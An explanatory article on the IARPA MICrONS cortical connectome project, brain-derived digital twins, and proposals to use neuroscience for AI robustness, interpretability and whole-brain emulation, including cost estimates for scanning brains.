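# IARPA MICrONS and neuroscience-based routes to AI and AI safety

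## What MICrONS measured and why it entered debates about AI

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) was a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agency that funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. It began in 2016 with about $100 million and a five-year plan. Scientists would record the activity of the neurons in one cubic millimetre of a rodent's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, trace how those neurons connect, and use the results to write better machine-learning algorithms. The recording and tracing largely worked. The programme comes up in arguments about AI, and lately about AI safety, because of the algorithms.

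A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses that connect them. Functional connectomics means recording neurons' activity in a living animal and then mapping the wiring of the same neurons. Researchers need the recording to learn what a neuron responds to and the wiring to learn which other neurons drive it. In 1979 Francis Crick gave this pair of measurements, for a cubic millimetre of brain, as an example of something it was no use asking for.

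IARPA hired three teams, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. David Cox at Harvard planned to work with rats. Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon, with the geneticist George Church, wanted to label every neuron with a DNA barcode and read the wiring from linked barcodes, a method nobody had yet used successfully. Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine worked on mice with the Allen Institute for Brain Science and Princeton University. This third team produced the dataset people now call "MICrONS".

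### From a living mouse to a wiring map

The whole dataset comes from a single mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Baylor group used an animal whose excitatory neurons (the ones that push other neurons towards firing) carried a protein that glows when calcium rushes into an active cell. They held the mouse's head still on a treadmill and filmed the glow through a laser microscope while it watched videos. They recorded 14 sessions within about a week. Each session lasted about 84 minutes and included 64 minutes of ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-rendered scenes. The rest was artificial patterns. The researchers showed six of the clips ten times per session to check whether a neuron responded the same way each time. They also tracked the mouse's running, eye movements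 and pupil size.

The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where staff cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it, because losing several slices in a row would make it hard to follow anything across the gap. Five automated electron microscopes photographed the slices over about six months, producing two petabytes of images.

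At Princeton, software aligned the images and neural networks traced each cell from slice to slice. Other networks found the synapses. In a sample that people had marked by hand, these networks found 89% of the synapses, and 96% of their detections were correct. The tracing worked well on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, but less well on the thin axons that carry the outputs of excitatory neurons, which often came out in pieces.

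Software makes errors when it traces neurons through microscope images, so its output needs proofreading. Proofreaders join fragments that belong together and split cells that the software has fused. By September 2024, the released map included just over a million edits, some of them automated. An axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, so a long axon can take one person about two weeks.

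The last step was to find each recorded neuron in the wiring map. The team aligned the two sets of images using some 2,900 landmarks, mostly cell bodies and branching blood vessels, and experts then matched neurons one at a time. Automated methods have since matched roughly 30,000 neurons or more, and they agree with the experts in 83% to 90% of cases, depending on the method and how many doubtful matches the researchers discard.

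Sources give very different sizes for the result because they count different things. IARPA speaks of 100,000 neurons, which was also the target in 2016. Bae and colleagues give the following:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| All cells, including non-neuronal ones | more than 200,000 |
| Neurons that the tracing separates individually | 84,035 |
| Neurons whose activity they recorded (estimate) | 75,909 |
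| Neurons in the wiring map that experts matched by hand to recordings | 15,439 |
| Neurons with a proofread axon | 1,433 |
| Synapses that the software detected | 524 million |

The second figure probably omits some neurons, since proofreading has so far covered only the larger of the two blocks the tissue ended up in. The recordings cover only excitatory neurons. The 1,433 is the relevant number for most questions about which neurons connect to which, but even there the map is incomplete. Bae and colleagues trace one fully proofread neuron with 1,412 output synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to an identifiable cell and the rest end on orphan fragments. Only 365 lead to a neuron that the team has also matched to a recording.

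The MICrONS dataset is still far more than anyone had before. The team's first-phase dataset was 400 times smaller, according to MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call datasets with structure and function from the same individual "exceptionally rare". Neuroscientists already knew that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other within the primary visual area. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a companion paper, uses the MICrONS data to extend that rule across cortical layers and between visual areas.

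### What the programme promised AI

IARPA had advertised MICrONS with different goals, which its *New funding opportunity* listed as learning a category from one example, grouping unlabelled data and parsing visual scenes, all "aiming towards human-like proficiency". Its call for proposals, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research*, described the best algorithms of the day as "brittle" and the brain as robust to noise and able to generalise from single examples. The algorithms and the brain already had similar architectures, so the gap presumably lay in the details of how they operated.

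Jacob Vogelstein, the programme's manager at the time, made a more careful case to Scientific American. Even if the brain represents what it sees as probabilities, he said, anyone turning that theory into code faces something like a million choices, and some combinations work well while others work badly. He argued that programmers had been guessing, and that measurements of cortex would narrow the options to those consistent with a system known to work. The mathematician David Mumford, who had no part in the programme, admired the plan to collect the data but thought that transferring the findings to artificial networks was "a little more far out".

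Mumford's doubt has held up fairly well. IARPA's *MICrONS*, the agency's summary of the finished programme, reports that a "neurally informed" algorithm beat the state of the art in a mid-2019 proof of concept, and that the final algorithms handled noise better in difficult visual scenes. It gives no scores and doesn't name the algorithm or the test. Better resistance to noise also falls well short of the original goal. David Markowitz, who took over as manager, illustrated that goal in 2018 for BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* with the example of a person who has seen a Segway once and will recognise the next one.

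The programme clearly left behind tools and data that anyone can download. Researchers used methods from MICrONS to reconstruct the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain. In an essay for The Transmitter, *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, Markowitz counts 12 companies that MICrONS researchers founded, which raised $170 million and produced $350 million in exits (sales of the companies or stock-market listings). Markowitz takes this as proof of the commercial potential of "intelligence science", but doesn't say what the companies sell. Firms that make microscopes or data software would count the same as firms with an algorithm taken from cortex.

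Markowitz still supports the original idea. The essay proposes a private institute, funded with at least $1 billion, that would map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years and use the principles it found to build language models that reason better. This is a forecast in a funding pitch, and the essay names no principle from the first cubic millimetre that has led to such an improvement. Others are still trying to apply the existing data to AI. *BioNIC* (2026), for example, describes an image classifier whose designers drew on the proofread MICrONS connectome to define their models.

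### Whether AI needs the brain

One disappointing programme doesn't settle whether cortex has algorithms worth copying. The general case for looking for them is the same as the case for NeuroAI, research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to study the brain. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) argues for this research partly from history. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years. Studies of animal learning inspired reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Attention, the central mechanism in language models, was also loosely inspired by the brain.

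Zador and colleagues also base their case on what AI lacked in 2022. Systems that won at Go couldn't fetch the board from a shelf, and changing a few pixels could ruin a program's play in a video game. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. They think most of what evolution built toward intelligence is in the circuits for sensing and moving that all animals share, and that abstract thought is a small, recent addition. So they propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its dam-building from a real beaver's. They admit that the hardest part will be working out which details of the brain matter for AI.

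Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, thinks this difficulty defeats most of the argument. Researchers can't identify the relevant details from data alone, because they must first know what kind of structure to look for, and that knowledge has usually come from outside neuroscience. Even the famous examples of brain-inspired AI relied on more than biology. Hubel and Wiesel found cells whose receptive fields (the patch of the visual scene that each cell responds to) varied a lot in size and layout, whereas a convolutional network assumes that all the units in a layer are shifted copies of one another. This assumption contradicts the biology, but it made the networks practical because the copies can share their weights, which leaves far fewer numbers to learn. Similarly, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote about much the same animal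 experiments in 1981 and 1990, but only the later work had the algorithm that made reinforcement learning take off, because by then they understood the mathematical problem better.

Gershman concludes that "the strongest constraints on algorithms will always come from the structure of the problems", but that if engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a decent sign the method is on the right track. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, adds the case of attention, whose history the two sides flatly disagree about. Murray writes that neuroscientists proposed an attention-like mechanism in 1998 but machine learning researchers ignored it. Computer scientists came up with their own in 2014 because their translation programs had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length vector and did badly on long ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language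 models, then improved on those programs by dropping recurrence, one of their more brain-like features.

Vogelstein's plan partly withstands this objection. Every team had computer scientists who brought theories with them, and the data would help them choose between versions of those theories, so the plan didn't rely on finding an algorithm in the cortex data alone. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt the likely payoff. If the problem itself determines most of the algorithm, brain data can only settle the rest, and engineers can often settle that by trial and error, without six months of electron microscopy. The brain seems most useful where engineers are stuck on something that brains appear to do well.

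### The roadmap for AI safety

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) write in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that safety has several problems of this sort. One is adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier confidently wrong. Another is the trouble AI has with unfamiliar situations. They grant that training on internet-scale data has eased the second problem, but they don't expect scale alone to solve either. Their paper is a roadmap of more than a hundred pages for neuroscientists who might work on AI safety and for safety funders who wonder whether neuroscience is worth funding.

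Tolias, who led one of the three MICrONS teams, is the only one of the roadmap's fifteen authors who is also an author on the 2025 dataset paper. Another, Anton Arkhipov, works at the Allen Institute, a main contractor. The roadmap draws on the programme's publications, listing the cubic millimetre among recent connectomes and citing the same work to show that researchers can record from an animal before they map its wiring.

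The roadmap sorts eight proposals by the kind of safety problem they address, using three headings that DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means a system responds safely to unexpected inputs. Specification means it does what people meant and doesn't exploit a loophole in what they said. Assurance means people can check it is working as intended, for instance by understanding its internals. Mineault and colleagues add a fourth label, simulation, for proposals that would copy a whole mind in the hope of getting all three.

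Three of the eight depend most directly on data of the MICrONS kind:

- Sensory digital twins are artificial neural networks trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus. Researchers would study how the twins achieve the robustness of real senses and build that into AI. This comes under robustness and mainly needs recordings.
- Embodied digital twins are models of an animal's brain and body learned from recorded activity and behaviour. These count as simulation, and a connectome is optional.
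- Biophysically detailed models are simulations built up from measured wiring and the electrical properties of neurons. They count as simulation too, and can't do without a connectome.

In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues favour approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. IARPA had instead wanted more capable algorithms, as had Zador and colleagues. Three of that group, Zador, Tolias and Adam Marblestone, also co-wrote the roadmap.

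The roadmap also addresses the worry that a faithful copy of a human brain might be no safer than any other AI, since humans wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. It proposes copying only the robustness of human perception and the capacity to cooperate. This approach suits sensory twins well enough, but it suits the two simulation proposals much less, because their appeal lies in copying a mind without first having to know which parts make it safe. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that selection is easiest at the level of computations and algorithms, and that using interpretability tools to steer a detailed simulation of a whole brain "remains speculative".

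## Digital twins of the visual cortex as a route to robust and interpretable AI

The sensory digital twin is the most concrete proposal from Mineault and colleagues. It is appealing because neuroscientists can take apart a network trained to imitate the cortex while the network is running, which they can't do with a living cortex.

### How a twin works

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes the digital twin of the MICrONS mouse. The model takes as input a video and measurements of the mouse watching it. One part of the model uses the position of the pupil to calculate where each part of the screen falls on the retina. Another turns running speed and pupil size into a signal for how alert the mouse is.

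Both feed the core, a shared network that processes the stimulus. The core has a memory, so its output depends on earlier frames as well as the current one. It turns the film into 512 maps, each showing the strength of some visual feature at every place in the scene.

The readout is the set of weights that turn the core's output into one neuron's response. For each neuron, the model learns a position on the maps, which roughly corresponds to the part of the visual field the neuron responds to, and 512 feature weights, which roughly describe the visual features it responds to. To predict the neuron's activity, the model multiplies the 512 values at that position by the weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and takes the exponential so that the prediction can't be negative.

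Training adjusts these parts to minimize the Poisson loss, which is the sum, over all neurons and moments, of r − y log r, where r is the predicted activity and y the recorded activity. For any given y, the loss is smallest when r equals y. Wang and colleagues found that training with this loss gave predictions 9.6% more accurate than training with the more common squared error did.

### New mice and new stimuli

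A single recording session provides too little data to train a good core. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts of the model to each new mouse. For comparison, they also trained a complete model for each new mouse using only that mouse's data.

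They scored both by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given how noisy the neurons are. On new natural films, the models with the shared core passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data from the new mouse, while the individual models needed more than 60 minutes.

The more interesting tests used types of stimuli that no part of the model was trained on: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. The shared core helped with all of them. On the striped patches, a model with the shared core needed 16 minutes of film data from a new mouse to pass 0.55, while individual models needed more than an hour. Mineault and colleagues compare 16 minutes with 76, but 76 minutes was the largest amount of training data that Wang and colleagues tried.

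The MICrONS mouse supplied an average of 42 minutes of usable training data per session. The shared core raised the median score across its neurons from 0.48–0.65, depending on the session, to 0.58–0.76. These scores are correlations, and squaring the ones achieved with the shared core suggests that the twin accounts for roughly a third to just under 60% of the neurons' predictable behaviour. That is very good for this field, but the twin still doesn't account for much of what the neurons do.

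### How much recording a twin needs

The usual measure of what a twin captures is FEVE, the fraction of explainable variance explained: how much of a neuron's predictable response a model captures, where 1 is perfect. Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of mice and macaques and found that FEVE follows a simple curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to each brain area, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The formula uses the logarithm of t, so each further step along the curve requires multiplying the recording time. Extrapolating the curves to a FEVE of 80% gives about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1 (the primary visual cortex), 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most 3 to 4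 hours.

These are best-case figures, because nearly all the studies used still images and most tested their models on images much like the training ones. Films should need more data, since a readout for moving stimuli has more to learn.

The curve also assumes that the core is right. Suppose a V1 neuron responds to an edge even when the edge shifts slightly. No weighted sum of pixel brightnesses behaves like that, so a core that passes on only raw pixels will never predict the neuron fully. Mineault and colleagues simulated this case and found that a poor core shrinks the whole curve:

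FEVE = R² σ(a log t + b log R² + c)

R² is the share of the neuron's behaviour that the core can express. A twin whose core has an R² of 0.5 can reach at most 0.50, even with unlimited recording. A recording long enough to bring a twin with a perfect core to 0.80 would bring this one to less than 0.40, because the b log R² term also slows learning.

Cores also improve much more slowly with data than readouts do. When Mineault and colleagues fitted their formula to an earlier set of mouse V1 results, the constant a was 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core. Doubling the data therefore moves the readout as far along its curve as multiplying the data by very roughly 180 moves the core along its own. But the core's data can come from many animals, which is why pooling eight mice helped Wang and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, a single cubic millimetre looks like a small source of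 data for the core, however thoroughly it is mapped.

### Whether robustness carries over to AI

A digital twin's predictive accuracy matters for AI safety only if brains resist adversarial examples, the twin captures what makes brains resistant, and engineers can transfer that property to an AI system.

People clearly resist adversarial examples, but it is less clear that this resistance lies in the neurons researchers record. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) gives a reason to doubt it. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with the correct labels. If this already makes networks as robust as the corresponding neurons, copying those neurons would add little robustness. The MICrONS data can't settle the question because nobody showed the mouse adversarial images.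 Mineault and colleagues themselves list the lack of such recordings as a bottleneck.

More direct evidence suggests that twins don't automatically capture the brain's robustness. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested models that use standard artificial networks to predict brain responses. The models predicted about equally well, but a barely visible change to an image could push a predicted response to the far end of its range. Networks trained for robustness were less affected. So a model can match the brain on ordinary images and still have the weakness that researchers hoped to fix by modeling the brain. Wang and colleagues' success with new stimuli doesn't rule out this weakness in the MICrONS twin, because those stimuli, such as dots and stripes, weren't designed to cause errors.

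Most of the evidence on transfer comes from neural data augmentation, which means training an image classifier to match brain recordings as well as labels. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. They calculated how similar the neurons' responses were for each pair of photographs. They then trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, with a penalty whenever its internal responses to a pair of photographs were more or less similar than the neurons' responses.

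The classifier got about 50% of test images right under the heaviest random noise, compared with about 20% for one trained normally. Mineault and colleagues list the gain as 22.5% at one noise level. Random noise is a much milder test than an adversarial attack, but Li and colleagues also found some improvement against attacks. Scrambling the mouse similarities left only part of the benefit, so the extra penalty alone doesn't explain the whole gain.

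The mouse recordings may still be unnecessary, because the useful part of the mouse V1 data seems to be computable from the images alone. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) found that the V1 similarities had a 0.83 correlation with similarities computed directly from the photographs' pixels. They replaced the neural targets with a crude rule that treats two images as nearly the same if their pixel similarity is above a threshold, and in most other cases as unrelated. This protected against random noise and two kinds of attack about as well as the mouse data did. Both methods failed against another attack, and neither protects nearly as well as adversarial training.

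Recordings from higher visual areas look more promising. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) analysed networks that earlier work had aligned with activity in seven areas of the human visual cortex. The networks were more robust the further along the visual pathway the data came from, and networks aligned with noise or with mismatched images were less robust. The aligned networks also relied more on coarse shapes and less on fine detail, but this seems to explain only part of their robustness. When Shao and colleagues pushed ordinary networks towards coarse detail directly, even a much larger shift brought only modest gains. So the human data seem to contain something useful that a simple image filter doesn't replace, and nobody has yet identified it. The comparison was with networks that had no special defence,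 so it doesn't show whether brain data beat the method engineers would otherwise use.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. The largest gain that Mineault and colleagues list, 37.1%, belongs to a network with a front end that simulates macaque V1. Many attacks use the network's gradients, which show how its output changes with each pixel, to find a weakness. If a front end only distorts the gradients, these attacks fail and the network looks more robust than it is. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to drop seven networks with this front end because a standard set of attacks didn't run properly on them, and they suspect that earlier results overestimated the networks' robustness. Across the 118 networks they did test, similarity to recorded brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness.

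Robustness doesn't require similarity to the brain either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with macaque V4 and IT, an area important for recognising objects. The networks' representations had moved away from those of ordinary networks but no closer to the monkeys'.

Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation that puts the transfer step in the best possible light. They took a small network that adversarial training had already made robust and used it as a stand-in for the brain. A second network, the student, then learned from it on simple artificial data. Unlike a brain, the teacher was robust for certain, and they could read all its activity without error. With the smallest training set and a fairly strong attack, the results were:

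| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| From the teacher's labels only | 45% |
| From the labels and by matching the teacher's internal similarities | 62% |
| By adversarial training | 68% |

Matching a robust teacher recovers most of the benefit, so the basic idea is sound. But it still performs worse than adversarial training, and combining the two added at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that doubling the computing power used for adversarial training could add about as much.

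Real recordings are also noisy. In a second simulation, on CIFAR-10, the benefit of matching shrank as noise in the teacher's activity grew, and eventually vanished. Li and colleagues had seen the same effect in mice. They got a large gain only when they first trained a model to predict the neurons' responses and used its cleaner predictions as the target instead of the raw recordings. This is probably the best argument for twins in this line of work, since a twin can remove noise that would otherwise make the recordings useless.

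Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust AI is "rather narrow", and they have more hope that the brain will inspire new algorithms. They keep looking because adversarial training takes so much computing. The best defences for CIFAR-sized images already took as much as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. That is a good reason to want another method, but no one has yet derived one from brain data.

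### Whether a twin can explain anything

Drawing inspiration from the cortex requires understanding what it does, and digital twins could help with that even if copying them fails. Recording time in live mice is scarce, and the MICrONS mouse can no longer be recorded, but researchers can run any number of experiments on its twin. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, another study built on mouse twins, examined neurons whose receptive fields have one part that requires a fixed pattern and another that tolerates variations. For each neuron, the researchers swapped 10,000 snippets of natural images into one part of the field and recorded the twin's predicted responses, a test that would take too long in a live mouse.

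Virtual experiments are useful only if their results match measurements from real neurons. Wang and colleagues checked this for about 30,000 neurons in three mice. Among the 11% most sharply tuned to the angle of a pattern, the twin's preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. Twins of other areas are less consistently accurate. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses twins of macaque neurons to describe in words what each neuron responds to. It kept 84% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4, because the twins predicted the rest too poorly.

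MICrONS lets researchers check what the model learned against the actual wiring, which other twins don't allow. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues did this with 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that receive synapses from them. As a control, they used neurons whose dendrites came close enough to the same axons to connect (within five thousandths of a millimetre) but formed no synapse.

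Because the readout has separate position and feature weights, Ding's team could test separately whether similarity in each predicted connections between neurons. Neurons with similar feature weights were more likely to connect than their physical closeness alone would predict, but neurons that responded to the same part of the scene were not. The twin was not trained on wiring data, so this is good evidence that its feature weights describe something real about the neurons.

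But the check covers only the readout. The core does the twin's processing, and nothing in it corresponds to particular cells or synapses. Ding's team say they treat the model "as a black box" and urge care in interpreting its internals. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several twins trained on the same mouse data and found that how well they predict neural activity doesn't fully determine their internal representations. A researcher who discovered how one core produces some response would still have to show that the cortex produces it the same way.

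The wiring rule itself may not be new to AI. Ding's team also trained an ordinary recurrent network to classify images, and it developed the same preference for connections between similar units. Deleting those connections reduced its accuracy more than deleting random ones. This makes it more likely that the rule is useful in the cortex, but it also means that a network can acquire the rule through standard training, without mouse data.

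A more general objection is that even unlimited experiments may not produce understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games. They had its complete wiring and could record or disable any transistor. When they disabled transistors one by one, they found some that stopped only Donkey Kong, but these weren't specific to the game. They did basic operations that it happened to need. The methods found structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information, which engineers already understood. Jonas and Kording had better access to their chip than anyone has to the MICrONS mouse, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

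AI researchers are in a similar position. They know every weight of a language model and can run it as often as they like. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Both teams were also responding to urgent present-day problems, so their decisions don't prove that full explanation is impossible. But they do make it risky to depend on, and the plan to reverse-engineer a twin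 relies on much the same methods.

A twin is far smaller than a language model, though, and explaining one of its properties is less work than explaining all of them. Researchers could search a twin for the smallest change to an image that disrupts its predictions, then show the altered image to a living mouse. If the mouse's real neurons responded much as they did to the original image, the twin would be missing whatever protects them, and its builders would know where to look. Mineault and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. The experiments would need a new animal, however, and researchers couldn't check the answer against its wiring unless someone mapped that animal's brain too.

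## From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain: what emulation needs and when

A sensory twin is only useful to AI if somebody works out which property of the cortex to copy. Whole-brain emulation, a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its behaviour, would avoid that step by copying everything. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the model must reproduce the behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of physical detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on a person's diary, which contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one.

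### Scanning a brain and finding its rules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by LessWrong user djbinder, divides the work into two tasks, neither of which is useful without the other. Scanning means recording which neurons in a particular brain connect, through which synapses, and how strongly. "Functionalization" means finding the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time.

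MICrONS made a start on both. It mapped roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse brain, and its recordings show the responses of many of the same neurons to films. But the recordings cover about a week in one animal's visual cortex. The microscopes imaged each synapse only once, after the mouse was dead, so researchers can learn little from the data about how synapses change as an animal learns.

Even without learning, wiring doesn't determine activity. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a connectome as a matrix whose entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. A simulation also requires the current each synapse passes, the signal's delay and how easily the receiving neuron fires. Electron microscopes show shapes but not which receptor proteins are at a synapse, so two synapses that look the same can behave differently. The connectome also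 doesn't show the changing levels of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond when an animal is, say, hungry or alert.

In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much such gaps matter. They built pairs of artificial networks with identical connections but different settings for the individual neurons. The shared wiring often did little to make the two networks' activity match. But when they also fitted one network to recordings from a small subset of the other's neurons, the activity of the remaining neurons tended to match too. This is encouraging for datasets like MICrONS, which have both wiring and recordings. However, their paired networks also shared the exact strength of every connection, which nobody has measured in the MICrONS mouse. The mapped block of cortex also receives many signals from neurons outside it.

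Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours or weeks. Most emulation work keeps synapses fixed. djbinder thinks such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a new memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for synaptic change might resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with a different temperament and way of learning.

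Finding better rules might mean growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to measure what changed. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be needed, but the memo estimates that a million would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

### What a scan would cost

Suppose four electron microscopes can image a cubic millimetre in five weeks, which is 20 microscope-weeks. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so imaging one would take 26 million microscope-weeks, or 500,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would take 50,000 microscopes. At the speed of MICrONS, where five microscopes took about six months, it would take about 325,000.

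The memo gives a more optimistic estimate for electron microscopes, 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain. It derives this from 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain, or 20 machines running for four years. The memo words the mouse figure as though someone had done the imaging, but it is an estimate, and the memo notes that no mouse connectome exists.

The largest expense in the older estimates, however, is proofreading, which means paying people to correct software's mistakes. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Mineault and colleagues estimate that mapping a human brain by electron microscopy would cost $20–59 trillion. That is close to the Wellcome total multiplied by the ratio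 of the two brains' volumes, so nearly all of it would be proofreaders' wages.

The same roadmap gives a hoped-for cost of less than $1 billion using light microscopes and barcodes. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells it to around twenty times its size, so that light microscopes can resolve synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, including some of the receptors that electron microscopes don't show. The barcodes are random combinations of proteins that give each neuron its own colour, which lets software match the pieces of an axon without a person tracing it. E11 Bio, a non-profit, is developing the barcodes, and Andrew Payne, who co-wrote the roadmap, works there.

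Estimates for a human brain therefore differ mainly in what they assume about technology:

| Source | Cost of a human scan | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mineault and colleagues | $20–59 trillion | Electron microscopes, with people correcting the tracing |
| Schons | about $100 billion | Software does nearly all the proofreading; equipment costs what it does now |
| djbinder | about $100 billion | Electron microscopes, imaging only |
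| djbinder | about $4 billion | Expansion microscopy with much faster optics, imaging only |
| Mineault and colleagues | under $1 billion | Barcodes and light microscopes work at full scale |

The two lowest figures depend on machines that don't yet exist in the necessary form. The expansion method that djbinder starts from would need about 900,000 microscope-years, several times more than electron microscopy. The $4 billion figure holds only if someone can combine this method with optics that are 56 times faster but currently too blurry to trace dense wiring.

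The assumption about proofreading is better supported. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting shape is for a real neuron. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Applied to the Wellcome estimate, that would reduce the cost of proofreading a mouse brain to $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging it. Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

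A human brain for $1 billion is much further off. The total cost would have to be about one cent per neuron, and proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. People still do a lot of the work. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the manual proofreading behind the newest fruit fly map at 44 person-years. That is about half an hour for each of its 166,700 neurons, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

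### How far simulations have got

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The most advanced simulation of it, BAAIWorm, crawls in a lifelike way but can't learn. Part of the difficulty is that the worm's movement makes its neurons harder to record. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half its neurons when researchers immobilise it and less than a third when it moves freely. Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain.

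Simulations of the fruit fly have worked better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly brain with a very simple model. They gave all of its roughly 140,000 neurons the same electrical properties and made the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding, much as in a real fly. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes another 2024 simulation, of the fly's optic lobe, that accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to which visual stimuli.

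So wiring can reveal much about function, at least in flies. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that their wiring drives much of what they do. Learning plays a larger part in the cortex of mammals, so a method that works on a fly may miss much more in the tissue MICrONS mapped.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly following a taste to food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. A few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body then set the fly's speed and direction, or start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate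 real flies, move the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and described the visual input as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affects behaviour.

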